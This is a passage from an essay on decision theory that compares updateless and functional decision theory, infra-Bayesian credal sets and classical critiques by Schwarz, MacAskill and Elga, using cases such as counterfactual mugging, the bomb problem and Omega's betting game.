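There are also situations where an updateful agent would rather stay as it is. Wei Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, describes a large population of updateless agents with a few causal agents among them. Random pairs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player knows which kind of agent the other is. Suppose both players get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. If 90% of the agents are updateless and cooperate, they average $2.70 each, while the causal agents, who always defect, average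 $4.60. A commenter replied that cheating is always profitable when everyone assumes you can't, which seems true. Even so, we cannot assume every capable agent would want to become updateless.

### The missing commitment

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a classical agent can admit that it would have committed itself to paying and still ask why a commitment it never made should bind it. Newcomb's problem offers an answer, because an agent that takes one box probably finds a million dollars in it, whether or not it made a commitment. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses only learns that it was never committed to paying, and it keeps its $100.

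One reply is that only agents who expect to break their plans need contracts. An updateless agent needs none, because it works out the same policy whenever it deliberates. This explains how such an agent can pay, but it doesn't give the classical agent a reason to do the same after the toss.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* tried to explain why one should pay with a story. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of which must win. You are out when the seller calls at your house, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. He wants his $100 back. Most people feel they owe it to him, although they agreed to nothing and already know that the ticket is worthless. Other commenters pointed out that you will go on seeing Bob and may want him to do the same again, whereas Omega never comes back. Also, Bob would presumably have handed over the winnings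 without predicting whether you would have repaid him. The story shows that people sometimes honour a bargain they would have made, but mostly for reasons that Nesov deliberately excluded.

The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* moves the whole issue out of decision theory by attributing the reasons for paying to something like cooperation with one's past self, while keeping all the usual recommendations. If that is right, the classical verdict could be correct about which act has the best consequences, and the agent should still pay. Updateless theorists usually go further and hold that the ex ante standpoint is the right one for judging a choice even if the agent never occupied it. The case for paying without a commitment depends on that claim.

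### Another possible self

Demski's post separates problems by who benefits from being updateless. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If it treats the prediction as settled, it takes both boxes, and the predictor, who expects this, leaves the closed box empty. An agent that sets its calculation aside and takes one box gets the million. Demski calls cases like this "all-upside" because the agent that makes the choice also gets the money.

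Demski calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". The agent who pays Omega gets nothing, and the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in. He adds that the claim that paying has a higher expected value is then quite subjective, since it depends entirely on the prior. He also thinks one can build a decision theory that is updateless only in all-upside cases. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who argues from Newcomb's problem to paying Omega, because a person could accept everything updateless theorists say about Newcomb's problem and still keep the $100.

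The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it devised independently, is an attempt to close the gap. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other side. An updateless agent makes $9,900 either way, while an agent that always ignores the branch it is not in makes nothing. So ignoring the other branch can leave an agent worse off even if it cares only about its own branch. But the payer here profits however the coin lands. An agent could pay because its choices on heads and tails are likely to match, and still refuse in the original problem, where a match would bring it nothing.

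Another reply is that if Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, the agent being asked for $100 may be the simulation, and its payment would earn the real agent $10,000. This gives even an updateful agent a reason to pay, if it cares about the real one. But the same reasoning can recommend policies that lose money on average. In the version where Omega asks for $101 and pays only $100, suppose it runs two simulations. An agent that thinks it has a two-thirds chance of being a simulation will pay. The updateless calculation avoids this mistake, so the simulation argument cannot be its justification.

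### Thin margins and high stakes

Now suppose Omega asks for $100 on tails and pays $101 on heads. A policy of paying gains an average of 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100, or 50 cents. An updateless agent that values every dollar equally will therefore hand over $100 on tails for the sake of that 50-cent average, even though it already knows it will get nothing in return.

This version separates full updatelessness from a milder view, on which an agent gives some weight to its possible self on heads, but less than it gives to itself. Such an agent pays in Nesov's version as long as that weight is above 1% of the weight it gives itself, but here, with $101 at stake, it has to be above 99%. Someone who finds it reasonable to pay in the original problem may therefore care a little about the other branch without accepting the updateless theory.

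A defender can say that few people would bother to bet $100 against $101 before the toss either. For most of us, losing $100 hurts slightly more than winning $101 helps, and an updateless agent with such preferences would refuse too. If we stipulate that the amounts are in utility, this reply no longer works, and the defender has to accept that the agent should pay. Dai's 2023 post explains why a person might be unwilling to. People seem to have what he calls indexical values, meaning that each of us cares especially about the person who is "me". Updateless decision theory assumes that agents have no such values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and cannot represent them.

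The updateless verdict stays the same if both amounts grow in proportion, which is also uncomfortable when the stakes are high. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined an Omega that would have explained how to build a safe AI if the coin had landed the other way, and that now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. One said he would do it, "of course". Another objected that anyone who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane, and a third called that a dodge. The objection does avoid the thought experiment, though it is sound advice for real life.

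### From which prior?

All these arguments use the agent's probability of heads before the toss, which is one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, from July 2009, already raised the question of where that probability comes from. If p is the prior probability of heads, paying is the better policy when p × $10,000 is greater than (1 − p) × $100, which means p must be above about 0.99%. An updateless agent with a lower p refuses. The question is easy to miss with a fair coin because everyone agrees on its probability.

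The prior also has to cover predictors other than Omega. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's figures, the policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

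A strictly updateless agent ignores both the fact that it has met Omega and the fact that the coin landed tails. It therefore pays in Nesov's problem only if its prior makes Omega sufficiently more likely than No-mega. This position is coherent, but its verdict depends on a prior that the problem statement doesn't supply. The agent could avoid this dependence by dismissing No-mega on the grounds that it has already met Omega, but it would then be using that meeting as evidence while still ignoring the coin. Another commenter asked what justifies treating the two facts differently.

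### Mathematical coins

The difficulty gets worse when Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. There was never a time when the digit could have come out either way, so "before the toss" can only mean "before the agent had worked it out". An agent whose prior includes all of arithmetic will refuse whenever Omega asks for money, while an agent whose prior includes none of it could hardly understand the offer.

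Demski uses the example of testing whether a large number is prime, and asks how many tests the agent should apply before it fixes its policy. Suppose Omega picks a 100-digit number that is not prime. It asks for $100 and says that it would have paid $10,000 if the number had been prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, or 0.43%, which is below the 0.99% threshold for paying, so an agent that knows only the size refuses. If it also notices that the number is odd, the probability doubles to 0.87%, and it still refuses. If it then checks that the number is not divisible by three, the probability rises to 1.3%, and it pays. If it finishes the calculation, it finds that the number is not prime and refuses. Each of these agents follows the updateless rule correctly, given what it knew when it fixed its policy.

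A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* built a formal model in which the agent can find only short proofs, the predictor can find longer ones, and the coin's value takes an even longer proof. The agent pays, but only because it can't prove that the coin's value is hard to prove, so it never works out what would happen if it refused. Demski and the commenter discussed a repair that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them with further computation. The agent would think for a short, fixed time, choose a policy, and stick to it. Demski worried that early beliefs may be very bad, and he saw no clear line between too little thought and too much.

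How Omega chooses its questions also matters. If Omega looks for complicated false statements and offers money only if they are true, an agent should not pay, however uncertain it is about each statement. Another participant in the discussion therefore suggested that the agent should consider how Omega chose the question. In May 2018, *Doubts about Updatelessness* reported growing doubt that full updatelessness was achievable.

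Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that agents face an unavoidable trade-off. Learning helps an agent pursue its goals, but an agent that lets its choices depend on what it learns may lose the benefits of cooperating with its other possible selves. As Soto says in the comments, an updateless policy can still make a later act depend on later information whenever this is worthwhile according to the prior. But the prior might be wrong about that, and an agent that fixes its policy early does so when it knows least. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, both might commit to driving straight before thinking about what the other will do. Soto concludes that the theory leaves open how much information to update on.

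One response is to let the agent revise its prior when it thinks of possibilities that had never occurred to it. *Open-minded updatelessness* develops this idea but finds that when an agent's awareness can grow, no policy can in general be both optimal ex ante and safe from exploitation by others. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) supports the approach, starting from a case in which Omega repeats the mugging on a single coin flip. An agent that judges every request the same way, from its original prior, would keep paying for as long as Omega kept asking.

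Dai has become less confident. In 2023 he listed the updateless treatment of mathematical facts among several major open problems, and wrote that he was "really not sure" whether the theory was on the right track. A commenter who works on infra-Bayesianism disagreed, arguing that later research had largely justified the theory's recommendations, even if none of the early formal versions was correct. The commenter considers the choice of prior subjective, because agents with different priors do well in different worlds. Dai had already said he would find such an answer unsatisfying.

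## The infra-Bayesian case against a single prior

Infra-Bayesians doubt that an agent in a complicated world can have a good single prior, whereas an updateless agent starts with a single prior and does not revise it. They accept the classical theorems about learning, but argue that when an agent is smaller than its world, its prior can hardly ever contain the grain of truth that those theorems require.

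In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alex Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory together, call the case where the condition holds "usually only a toy model". They want guarantees that assume only that the environment has some simple properties an agent can exploit. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, gives another reason to want them. A Bayesian agent does well on average over the worlds in its prior, but if the world it lives in isn't one of them, that average doesn't guarantee that it will do well there.

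### Can an agent model a world that contains it?

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave two arguments that an agent's hypotheses can't include the world that contains it. One is that an agent might hear a prediction of its own behaviour and do the opposite. The other is that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole. A world that contains the agent takes at least as much computation as the agent does, so it can't be one of the hypotheses.

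An imaginary machine containing a copy of the agent's forecasting program makes the argument about defiance precise. Before each coin flip, the machine runs the copy and shows the face to which the program assigns the lower probability. The agent therefore never assigns a probability above one half to the face that appears. If the agent's prior gave the machine positive weight, then by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem the agent's probability for the correct face would approach one. That probability never exceeds one half, so the prior must give the machine zero weight. The prior of any agent that forecasts by running a program therefore leaves out at least one environment that another program could produce.

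A bigger prior runs into the same problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, so a world with a second AIXI in it is missing from the first one's prior. Ordinary agents have similar trouble, because if Alice simulates Bob while he is simulating her, neither simulation finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution in which every agent can consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about what such agents will do. Kosoy objects that there are many possible oracles and that all the agents must use the same one, as if somebody had coordinated their designs in advance.

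### Compression and shortcuts

The argument is weak in the simpler form people often give it, that an agent can't fit inside its own head. Programs called quines print their own complete source code. A quine stores a description of all of its code except the stored text, and fills that gap by copying the text. An agent might likewise store a compressed description of the world with a gap where the description itself belongs.

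An agent with m bits of memory cannot have a separate description for each of the 2ⁿ possible states of an n-bit environment if n is larger than m, but it only needs descriptions of the likely states. Even a very large environment can have a short description. For example, a world of a trillion bits that are all zero takes one line to describe.

The objection shows that size alone doesn't rule out an exact model, but not that the agent could use one. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) points out that nonrealizability remains a problem if the agent knows the true hypothesis but lacks the resources to compute its predictions. An agent with its own source code would still have to run the code to find out what it will do, and that run would include this same attempt to find out.

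A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned whether a learner needs to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. The learner can't simulate either rule in general, because nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large graphs. But it can find out which rule is true with one query, by asking about a graph of ten points that are all joined. The answer is 10 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

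Kosoy accepted the example but thought it contrived. We build learning algorithms because we don't know much about the world in advance, so the hypotheses have to be broad and mostly uninformative. She considers it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a feasibly learnable set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. Her reply seems right. The example is also limited, because a learner that has identified the rule still can't predict the number for a large graph, so it wouldn't know how to bet on it. Kosoy notes elsewhere that in some problems the best policy is easy to find even though the environment is hard to simulate, but she regards these as degenerate cases.

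The claim that an agent can never have an exact model of its world is too strong. Infra-Bayesians can rely on the weaker claim that nobody can count on an agent having one, but they also have to show that lacking one does some harm.

### What goes wrong with the doubling coin

Their simplest example is the coin with doubling runs, which the agent forecasts by Laplace's rule, as if the coin had a fixed bias. Suppose the coin has just finished a run of heads, and there have been r runs in all. Then the number of flips is n = 2ʳ − 1, the number of heads is h = (2ʳ⁺¹ − 1)/3, and the estimate for heads is

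(h + 1)/(n + 2) = (2ʳ⁺¹ + 2) / (3 × (2ʳ + 1)) = 2/3.

After a run of tails, the estimate for tails is slightly below two thirds, and approaches that figure as the runs get longer. Either way, the agent takes a while to change its mind in the next run:

| Run | Probability of the correct face at the start | Flips where the agent favours the wrong face | Flips where it is undecided | Flips where it favours the correct face |
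|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tails | 0.33 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 heads | 0.35 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 32 tails | 0.33 | 11 | 1 | 20 |

The agent is wrong for about the first third of each run, and its estimates never settle. Still, if it bet a dollar at even odds on whichever face it favoured, it would win 34 bets in these three runs and lose 19. It would lose money overall only to somebody who knew the pattern and chose when to bet, for example by offering only the 19 bets it loses.

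A Bayesian can also reply that the prior was needlessly narrow. Suppose the agent instead applied Laplace's rule to whether each flip differs from the one before. After 1,023 flips there have been nine changes in 1,022 opportunities, so the agent would put the chance of another change at 10/1,024, or about 1%. It would be badly wrong only once per run. This prior doesn't contain the truth either, but it predicts well. The coin is therefore evidence against one narrow prior. The machine that defies the agent's forecasts is a more general objection, because such a machine can be built to defeat any forecasting program.

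Some Bayesian guarantees hold even when the prior leaves out the true hypothesis, but Diffractor and Vanessa found none that suited their purpose. The best result they found for passive prediction, by Cosma Shalizi, requires an ergodic environment, which roughly means that its long-run frequencies settle down. The doubling coin's frequencies never settle, because the share of heads swings between one third and two thirds forever.

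The agent could also add hypotheses as it thinks of them, including the doubling pattern once it noticed it. Wenmackers and Romeijn developed a version of this "open-minded" Bayesianism. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, their version loses the classical guarantee that the agent's forecasts will almost surely merge with the truth, though a modified version keeps a form of it. Both versions require somebody to think of the true hypothesis eventually, which infra-Bayesians consider unrealistic for the world as a whole.

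Economists often study agents whose priors exclude the truth, and they don't always find that a better model would help those agents. In *Which misspecifications persist*, each generation learns from data that the previous one produced, and models that lead to better actions spread. A population may keep a mistaken model even when another fits the data better, because the better-fitting model would lead to worse actions. A prior that excludes the truth is therefore a risk to the agent, and how much harm it does depends on the decisions the agent faces.

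### Credal sets and maximin

The infra-Bayesian remedy is to let a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. It represents such a hypothesis as a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. For a single coin flip, a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, here 0.3 and 0.45. Convex means that the set includes every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

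The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of a credal set. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. Since the agent can't average over the members, it judges a policy π by its worst expected utility and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

π* = argmax over π of ( min over P in C of E_P[U | π] ).

Here C is the credal set and E_P[U | π] is the expected utility of π if P is the true distribution. This is the maximin rule. Infra-Bayesians imagine an opponent called Murphy who sees the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution in C. As long as the true distribution is in C, the agent's expected utility can't be lower than this worst case, and it will usually be higher if there is no such opponent. Convexity does no harm under this rule. A policy's expected utility under an average of two distributions lies between its expected utilities under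 each, so adding the average to C never changes the worst case.

Suppose a world consists of two bits, and the agent knows that the first is 0 but nothing about the second. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives the world 00 probability p and the world 01 probability 1 − p, with p from 0 to 1. Someone offers it bets that pay $1.10 if they win and cost $1 if they lose.

| Bet | Expected value | Worst case | Value to a Bayesian with p = ½ |
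|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit is 0 | $1.10 | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| The second bit is 0 | 2.1p − 1 | −$1 | $0.05 |
| The second bit is 1 | 1.1 − 2.1p | −$1 | $0.05 |

The maximin agent takes the first bet and declines the other two. The Bayesian would take any of them, because at a probability of one half, either bet on the second bit looks slightly favourable.

Kosoy uses the same idea with an infinite sequence of bits. The hypothesis "all the odd bits are 0" becomes the set of all distributions under which the odd bits are certain to be 0. The even bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce. Daniel Filan, who interviewed her for AXRP, asked why a Bayesian couldn't spread a prior over the whole set. Kosoy answered that averaging the set turns it back into a single distribution, which must also predict the even bits. A Bayesian agent can use only distributions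 simple enough to compute, so it has what she calls a "dogmatic belief" that the world is simple.

Kosoy herself reports a partial answer to this within Bayesianism. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian method that considers every computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that one version of it learns to predict a computable part of a sequence even if the sequence as a whole is uncomputable. It would learn that the odd bits are 0, even though its prior doesn't include the true hypothesis. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists extending the result to random patterns as an open problem. The method would also still assign probabilities to the even bits, and an agent using it would bet on them.

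Infra-Bayesians keep a prior of sorts. The agent usually has several hypotheses, each one a credal set Cᵢ with a weight wᵢ, and the value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ wᵢ × (min over P in Cᵢ of E_P[U | π]).

If the true distribution belongs to one of these sets, the agent may be able to learn that property of the world and exploit it. The theory therefore still has a grain-of-truth condition, but an easier one, because a set can contain the true distribution even if nobody can describe that distribution exactly. The set of all distributions satisfies the condition trivially, but an agent with only that hypothesis would decline every bet it could lose, which comes close to the paralysis that the reader of Wentworth's post counted against a theory. The sets are therefore hard to choose, because making them large enough to contain the truth may make the agent useless.

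Credal sets are older than infra-Bayesianism and have other uses. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) applies them to machine-learning models whose data in use differ from their training data. It argues that one can infer a credal set from several training sets, and derives bounds on the model's error with and without assuming realizability. An agent in a wholly new situation may have no such training sets, so its designers would have to get the credal set from somewhere else.

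### Bob and Omega's questions

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes the infra-Bayesians' main example of harm, a betting game. The game has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks Bob one of them, and he may say yes, say no, or decline to bet. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1.

Bob is a Bayesian who thinks that he has an even chance of being right about whichever question he hears. He therefore values a bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, and accepts. But Omega knows the true answers and can predict what Bob will say. Suppose he would say yes to both questions:

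| True answer to A | True answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A | +$1.10 |
| Yes | No | B | −$1 |
| No | Yes | A | −$1 |
| No | No | A | −$1 |

Each row has a probability of one quarter. Bob escapes only if he would have been right about both questions, so he loses an average of

0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475

a round. Any other pair of answers gives the same result, because there is always exactly one row in which both are right.

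Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also thinks that each question has an even chance of "yes", but she assigns no probabilities to how Omega chooses between them. Her credal set includes every method of choosing, so for any pair of answers it includes the method in the table, and her worst case if she bets is at most −$0.475. Betting only when she hears question A doesn't help, because Omega could ask A whenever she would be wrong about it and B otherwise, and she would lose 50 cents a round on average. Declining is worth $0 however Omega chooses, so she declines.

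If Omega were friendly and preferred questions Bob would get right, Bob would win three quarters of the time and gain an average of 57.5 cents, while Ingrid would get nothing because of her caution. If Omega chose questions at random, she would give up five cents a round.

### Could Bob have declined?

A Bayesian who suspects Omega can refuse to bet as well. Suppose Bob gives a probability of q to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions to make him lose, and otherwise believes that it picks them at random. A bet is then worth

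(1 − q) × $0.05 − q × $0.475 = $0.05 − q × $0.525,

which is negative once q is above about 9.5%. Bob doesn't need to know how Omega makes its predictions, and he certainly doesn't need to simulate Omega. A modest suspicion is enough.

However, whether Bob bets depends on how he reasons. If he is a causal decision theorist, he assumes that his reply has no effect on the true answer. So once he has heard the question, he assigns some probability p to the answer being yes, and p is the same whatever he is about to say. Either p or 1 − p is at least one half, so the bet on the likelier answer is worth at least five cents to him, and he takes it. He does this whatever he believes about how Omega selects its questions. If he is an evidential decision theorist, he treats his own reply as evidence about the answer. If he says yes, Omega has probably asked a question whose answer is no, and vice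 versa. He expects to lose either way, so he declines.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* concludes that Bob must either lose money or believe in "an odd causal structure". This seems too harsh on evidential Bob, who believes only what the problem says about Omega, that it predicts his reply and chooses the question accordingly. The example therefore counts strongly against combining a single prior with causal decision theory, but much less against having a single prior.

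Bob could also answer at random. If he tosses a fair coin after he hears the question, and Omega can't predict the toss, he will be right half the time whatever Omega asks. He gains an average of five cents a round, which is better than declining. But a causal Bayesian with a p of one half has no reason to toss the coin, because he expects to make five cents with any answer. Maximin gives Ingrid a reason to toss it, if she can trust it. Diffractor and Vanessa deliberately don't assume that she can. In their theory, a random number generator is part of the environment, and it might be biased, or Omega might be able to read it. If Ingrid's credal set includes those possibilities, she declines.

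Bob still has to think of the trick. If he doesn't, he might learn from his losses. After 20 rounds with five wins, Laplace's rule would put his chance of winning the next round at 6/22, or 27%, when he needs about 48% to break even. A more patient Omega could let him win small bets until he trusted it and then raise the stakes. Bob could suspect that too, but he would need to form a hypothesis for each new trick and assign it a probability. Ingrid can decline without identifying any trick. She does have to recognize that she shouldn't assign probabilities to Omega's choice of question. If her credal set had assumed that Omega chooses at random, she would have lost as much as Bob.

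### An unmet hypothesis and a rejected verdict

In counterfactual mugging, updateless theorists accept the classical agent's view of the facts and reject only its choice. Kosoy and Appel object earlier in Bob's reasoning, to the figure of one half he uses in his calculation. His prior leaves out how Omega behaves, so the classical theorems give him no reason to trust that figure.

This gives infra-Bayesians a kind of evidence that updateless theorists lack. Bob expects to make $50 over 1,000 rounds but loses $475 on average, so his forecast was wrong by his own standard, which is money. Unlike the agent who refuses to pay Omega, he can't defend himself by saying that only some of the rounds should count.

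Kosoy also defends expected utility in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, partly because so much successful work in game theory and control theory relies on it. She thinks critics should offer a better alternative or a specific problem it can't solve, and says that infra-Bayesianism came from working on specific problems. She adds that one can redescribe the theory as ordinary expected-utility maximization in a zero-sum game against Murphy. This keeps the mathematics of expected utility, though Bob would reasonably ask why he should act as if Murphy existed.

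Bob's losses show that his probabilities were unreliable, which is a reason to stop relying on them but not a reason to adopt maximin in particular. Evidential Bob avoids the same losses with a single prior. And when Ingrid declines the bet, she gives the possible loss of 47.5 cents priority over the possible gain of 57.5 cents from a friendly Omega. Someone more hopeful could bet with the same credal set. The failure of a theorem's hypothesis doesn't settle whether an agent without probabilities should plan for the worst. That is a question about how to choose, much like the one that divides updateless theorists from their critics.

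## The view that the classical verdicts were right

Many philosophers and economists think that the classical theory's verdicts are correct and the ones meant to replace them are mistakes, so the agent should keep its $100 when Omega asks for it. Others like the replacement verdicts but deny that they are new, because a classical theorist can reach them by describing the problems differently. On this view, the agent can pay Omega without giving up any part of the classical theory.

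### Blackmail

Few academic decision theorists accept functional decision theory. According to a 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, one could count them on one hand. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a philosophy journal, and he explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he thinks the theory is wrong.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin the victim unless they make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim knows that nothing like this will ever happen to them again. According to functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane, because it is too late for the victim to avoid the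 threat and they can escape ruin for only $1.

A defender replied that the victim might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and that refusing makes it likely that the threat is never real. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He admitted that neither side can prove its judgement about the case from neutral premises.

The case requires an extremely accurate blackmailer. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but threatens refusers only by mistake. A policy of paying costs $1. A policy of refusing costs $1 million multiplied by the chance of a mistake, so it is better ex ante only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If the rate is one in a thousand, refusing costs $1,000 on average, and an updateless agent would pay the dollar.

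Schwarz gives another case, Procreation, in which followers of functional decision theory have worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A causal decision theorist in his position notes that he already exists, and stays childless and happy. An updateless agent that does not take its own existence for granted seems to face the same problem.

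### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) describes a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent's choice. She put the bomb in Left only because she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note explaining this. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

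Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying $100 for Right. Functional decision theory recommends Left, because if the agent's decision procedure output Left, the predictor would almost certainly have left that box empty. MacAskill argues that this violates what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility.

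An agent who pays Omega violates the same principle, since the agent is certain that it will lose $100 and get nothing back. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay has therefore already rejected the principle, so it isn't a neutral premise. The example itself is a stronger argument than the principle, since many people who would give Omega $100 would not burn to death to save that amount.

Before the predictor acts, however, taking Left is a good policy for nearly everyone. Left is free and harmless unless the predictor makes a mistake, so it beats paying $100 as long as the agent thinks burning to death is less bad than losing 10²⁶ dollars, which is nearly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. People accept far greater risks of death when they cross a busy road to save a few dollars. The bomb case therefore has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with the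 numbers chosen to make sticking to the policy look as bad as possible.

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Demski compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who has just lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one and complains that it was a bad bet. He thinks a decision problem should come with a "construction", a well-specified way of putting agents into the situation, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all of it. Agents who take Left do best by that standard. But the comparison is weak, because the gambler has already lost the money, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box. Demski's standard is coherent, but the agent still needs a reason to apply it at that moment.

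Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it took Left, so a bomb in the real box means the predictor made her one mistake. An updateless agent can then survive by planning to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent would reason that its choice matters only if it is real, and so take Right. Updateless decision theory does not allow for such indexical values, so the commenter conceded that the case counts against applying it to people.

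### Does the theory have definite verdicts?

Functional decision theory takes account of a prediction only if the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. But as MacAskill says, a predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, and predict from that without running the agent's procedure. The theory then seems to recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

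It can also be unclear whether two machines run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it prints a minus sign where ours prints none, and none where ours prints one. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreign sign has the opposite meaning to ours, and different things if it has the same meaning. He thinks the answer depends on how the sign is interpreted, and that no physical fact settles it.

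Schwarz has a related worry. To evaluate an option, the agent supposes that a mathematical function gives an output that it does not give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that the closed box contains a round square. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares co-wrote in defence of the theory, accepts that the theory will need a non-trivial account of such suppositions and of similarity between algorithms. Demski also calls this a grave difficulty, though he believes every decision theory will eventually face it.

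These objections are serious for functional decision theory, but they do not affect the argument about Omega's coin. Counterfactual mugging specifies what Omega will do under each policy, so an agent can compare the policies without supposing anything impossible. Demski makes the same point about single-player games in general, where updateless decision theory gives definite answers.

Demski also has a good answer to another of MacAskill's objections. Suppose you initially expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, then taste both and find that you prefer hummus. MacAskill thinks that maximizing expected utility by the prior would still mean eating avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by that prior is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. The classical and updateless theories agree here, as they do about following a weather forecast.

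### Two bets worth five dollars

Classical theorists have also defended the single prior against credal sets. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities. His example uses two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you Bet A and, immediately after you accept or decline it, Bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming, and you learn nothing about H in between. Suppose your probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%.

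| | H is true | H is false | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 |
| Accept B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Decline both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Declining both bets is irrational, because accepting both guarantees $5. An agent with a single probability never declines both, since Bet A is favourable below 60% and Bet B above 40%. Elga lists many rules for credal sets that permit an agent to decline both, including the maximin rule of the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

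The charge is correct if a maximin agent looks at each bet separately, since each has a negative worst case. But the agent in the example knows about both bets, and if it applies maximin to policies, it accepts both. It doesn't have to bind itself to that policy, because once it has accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B replaces a worst case of −$5 with a certain gain of $5.

Elga considers several ways of linking the two choices and rejects them all. On one proposal, acting narrows the agent's range of probabilities to fit what it has done. A person who puts on a rain poncho would then have to become more confident of rain, which is absurd. On another, an agent who declines Bet A also forms a plan to accept Bet B. Elga objects that an agent who cares only about money has the same reasons for and against Bet B whether it has declined Bet A or never heard of it. He is right, but neither proposal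 is needed to explain the maximin agent just described. It accepts Bet B because holding Bet A changes how much money it stands to gain or lose.

In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich also defend maximin against Elga's objection. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

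Elga also objects to rules that turn a vague range into an exact price. An agent that used the midpoint of its range would pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. But if the evidence is too vague to justify a precise probability, it is odd that it should justify a precise price. Maximin also sets an exact price, here $10. This is awkward for philosophers who use ranges because they think vague evidence forbids precision. Infra-Bayesians use ranges for a different reason. They want a guarantee about the worst case, and that guarantee can be exact.

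### Sunk costs

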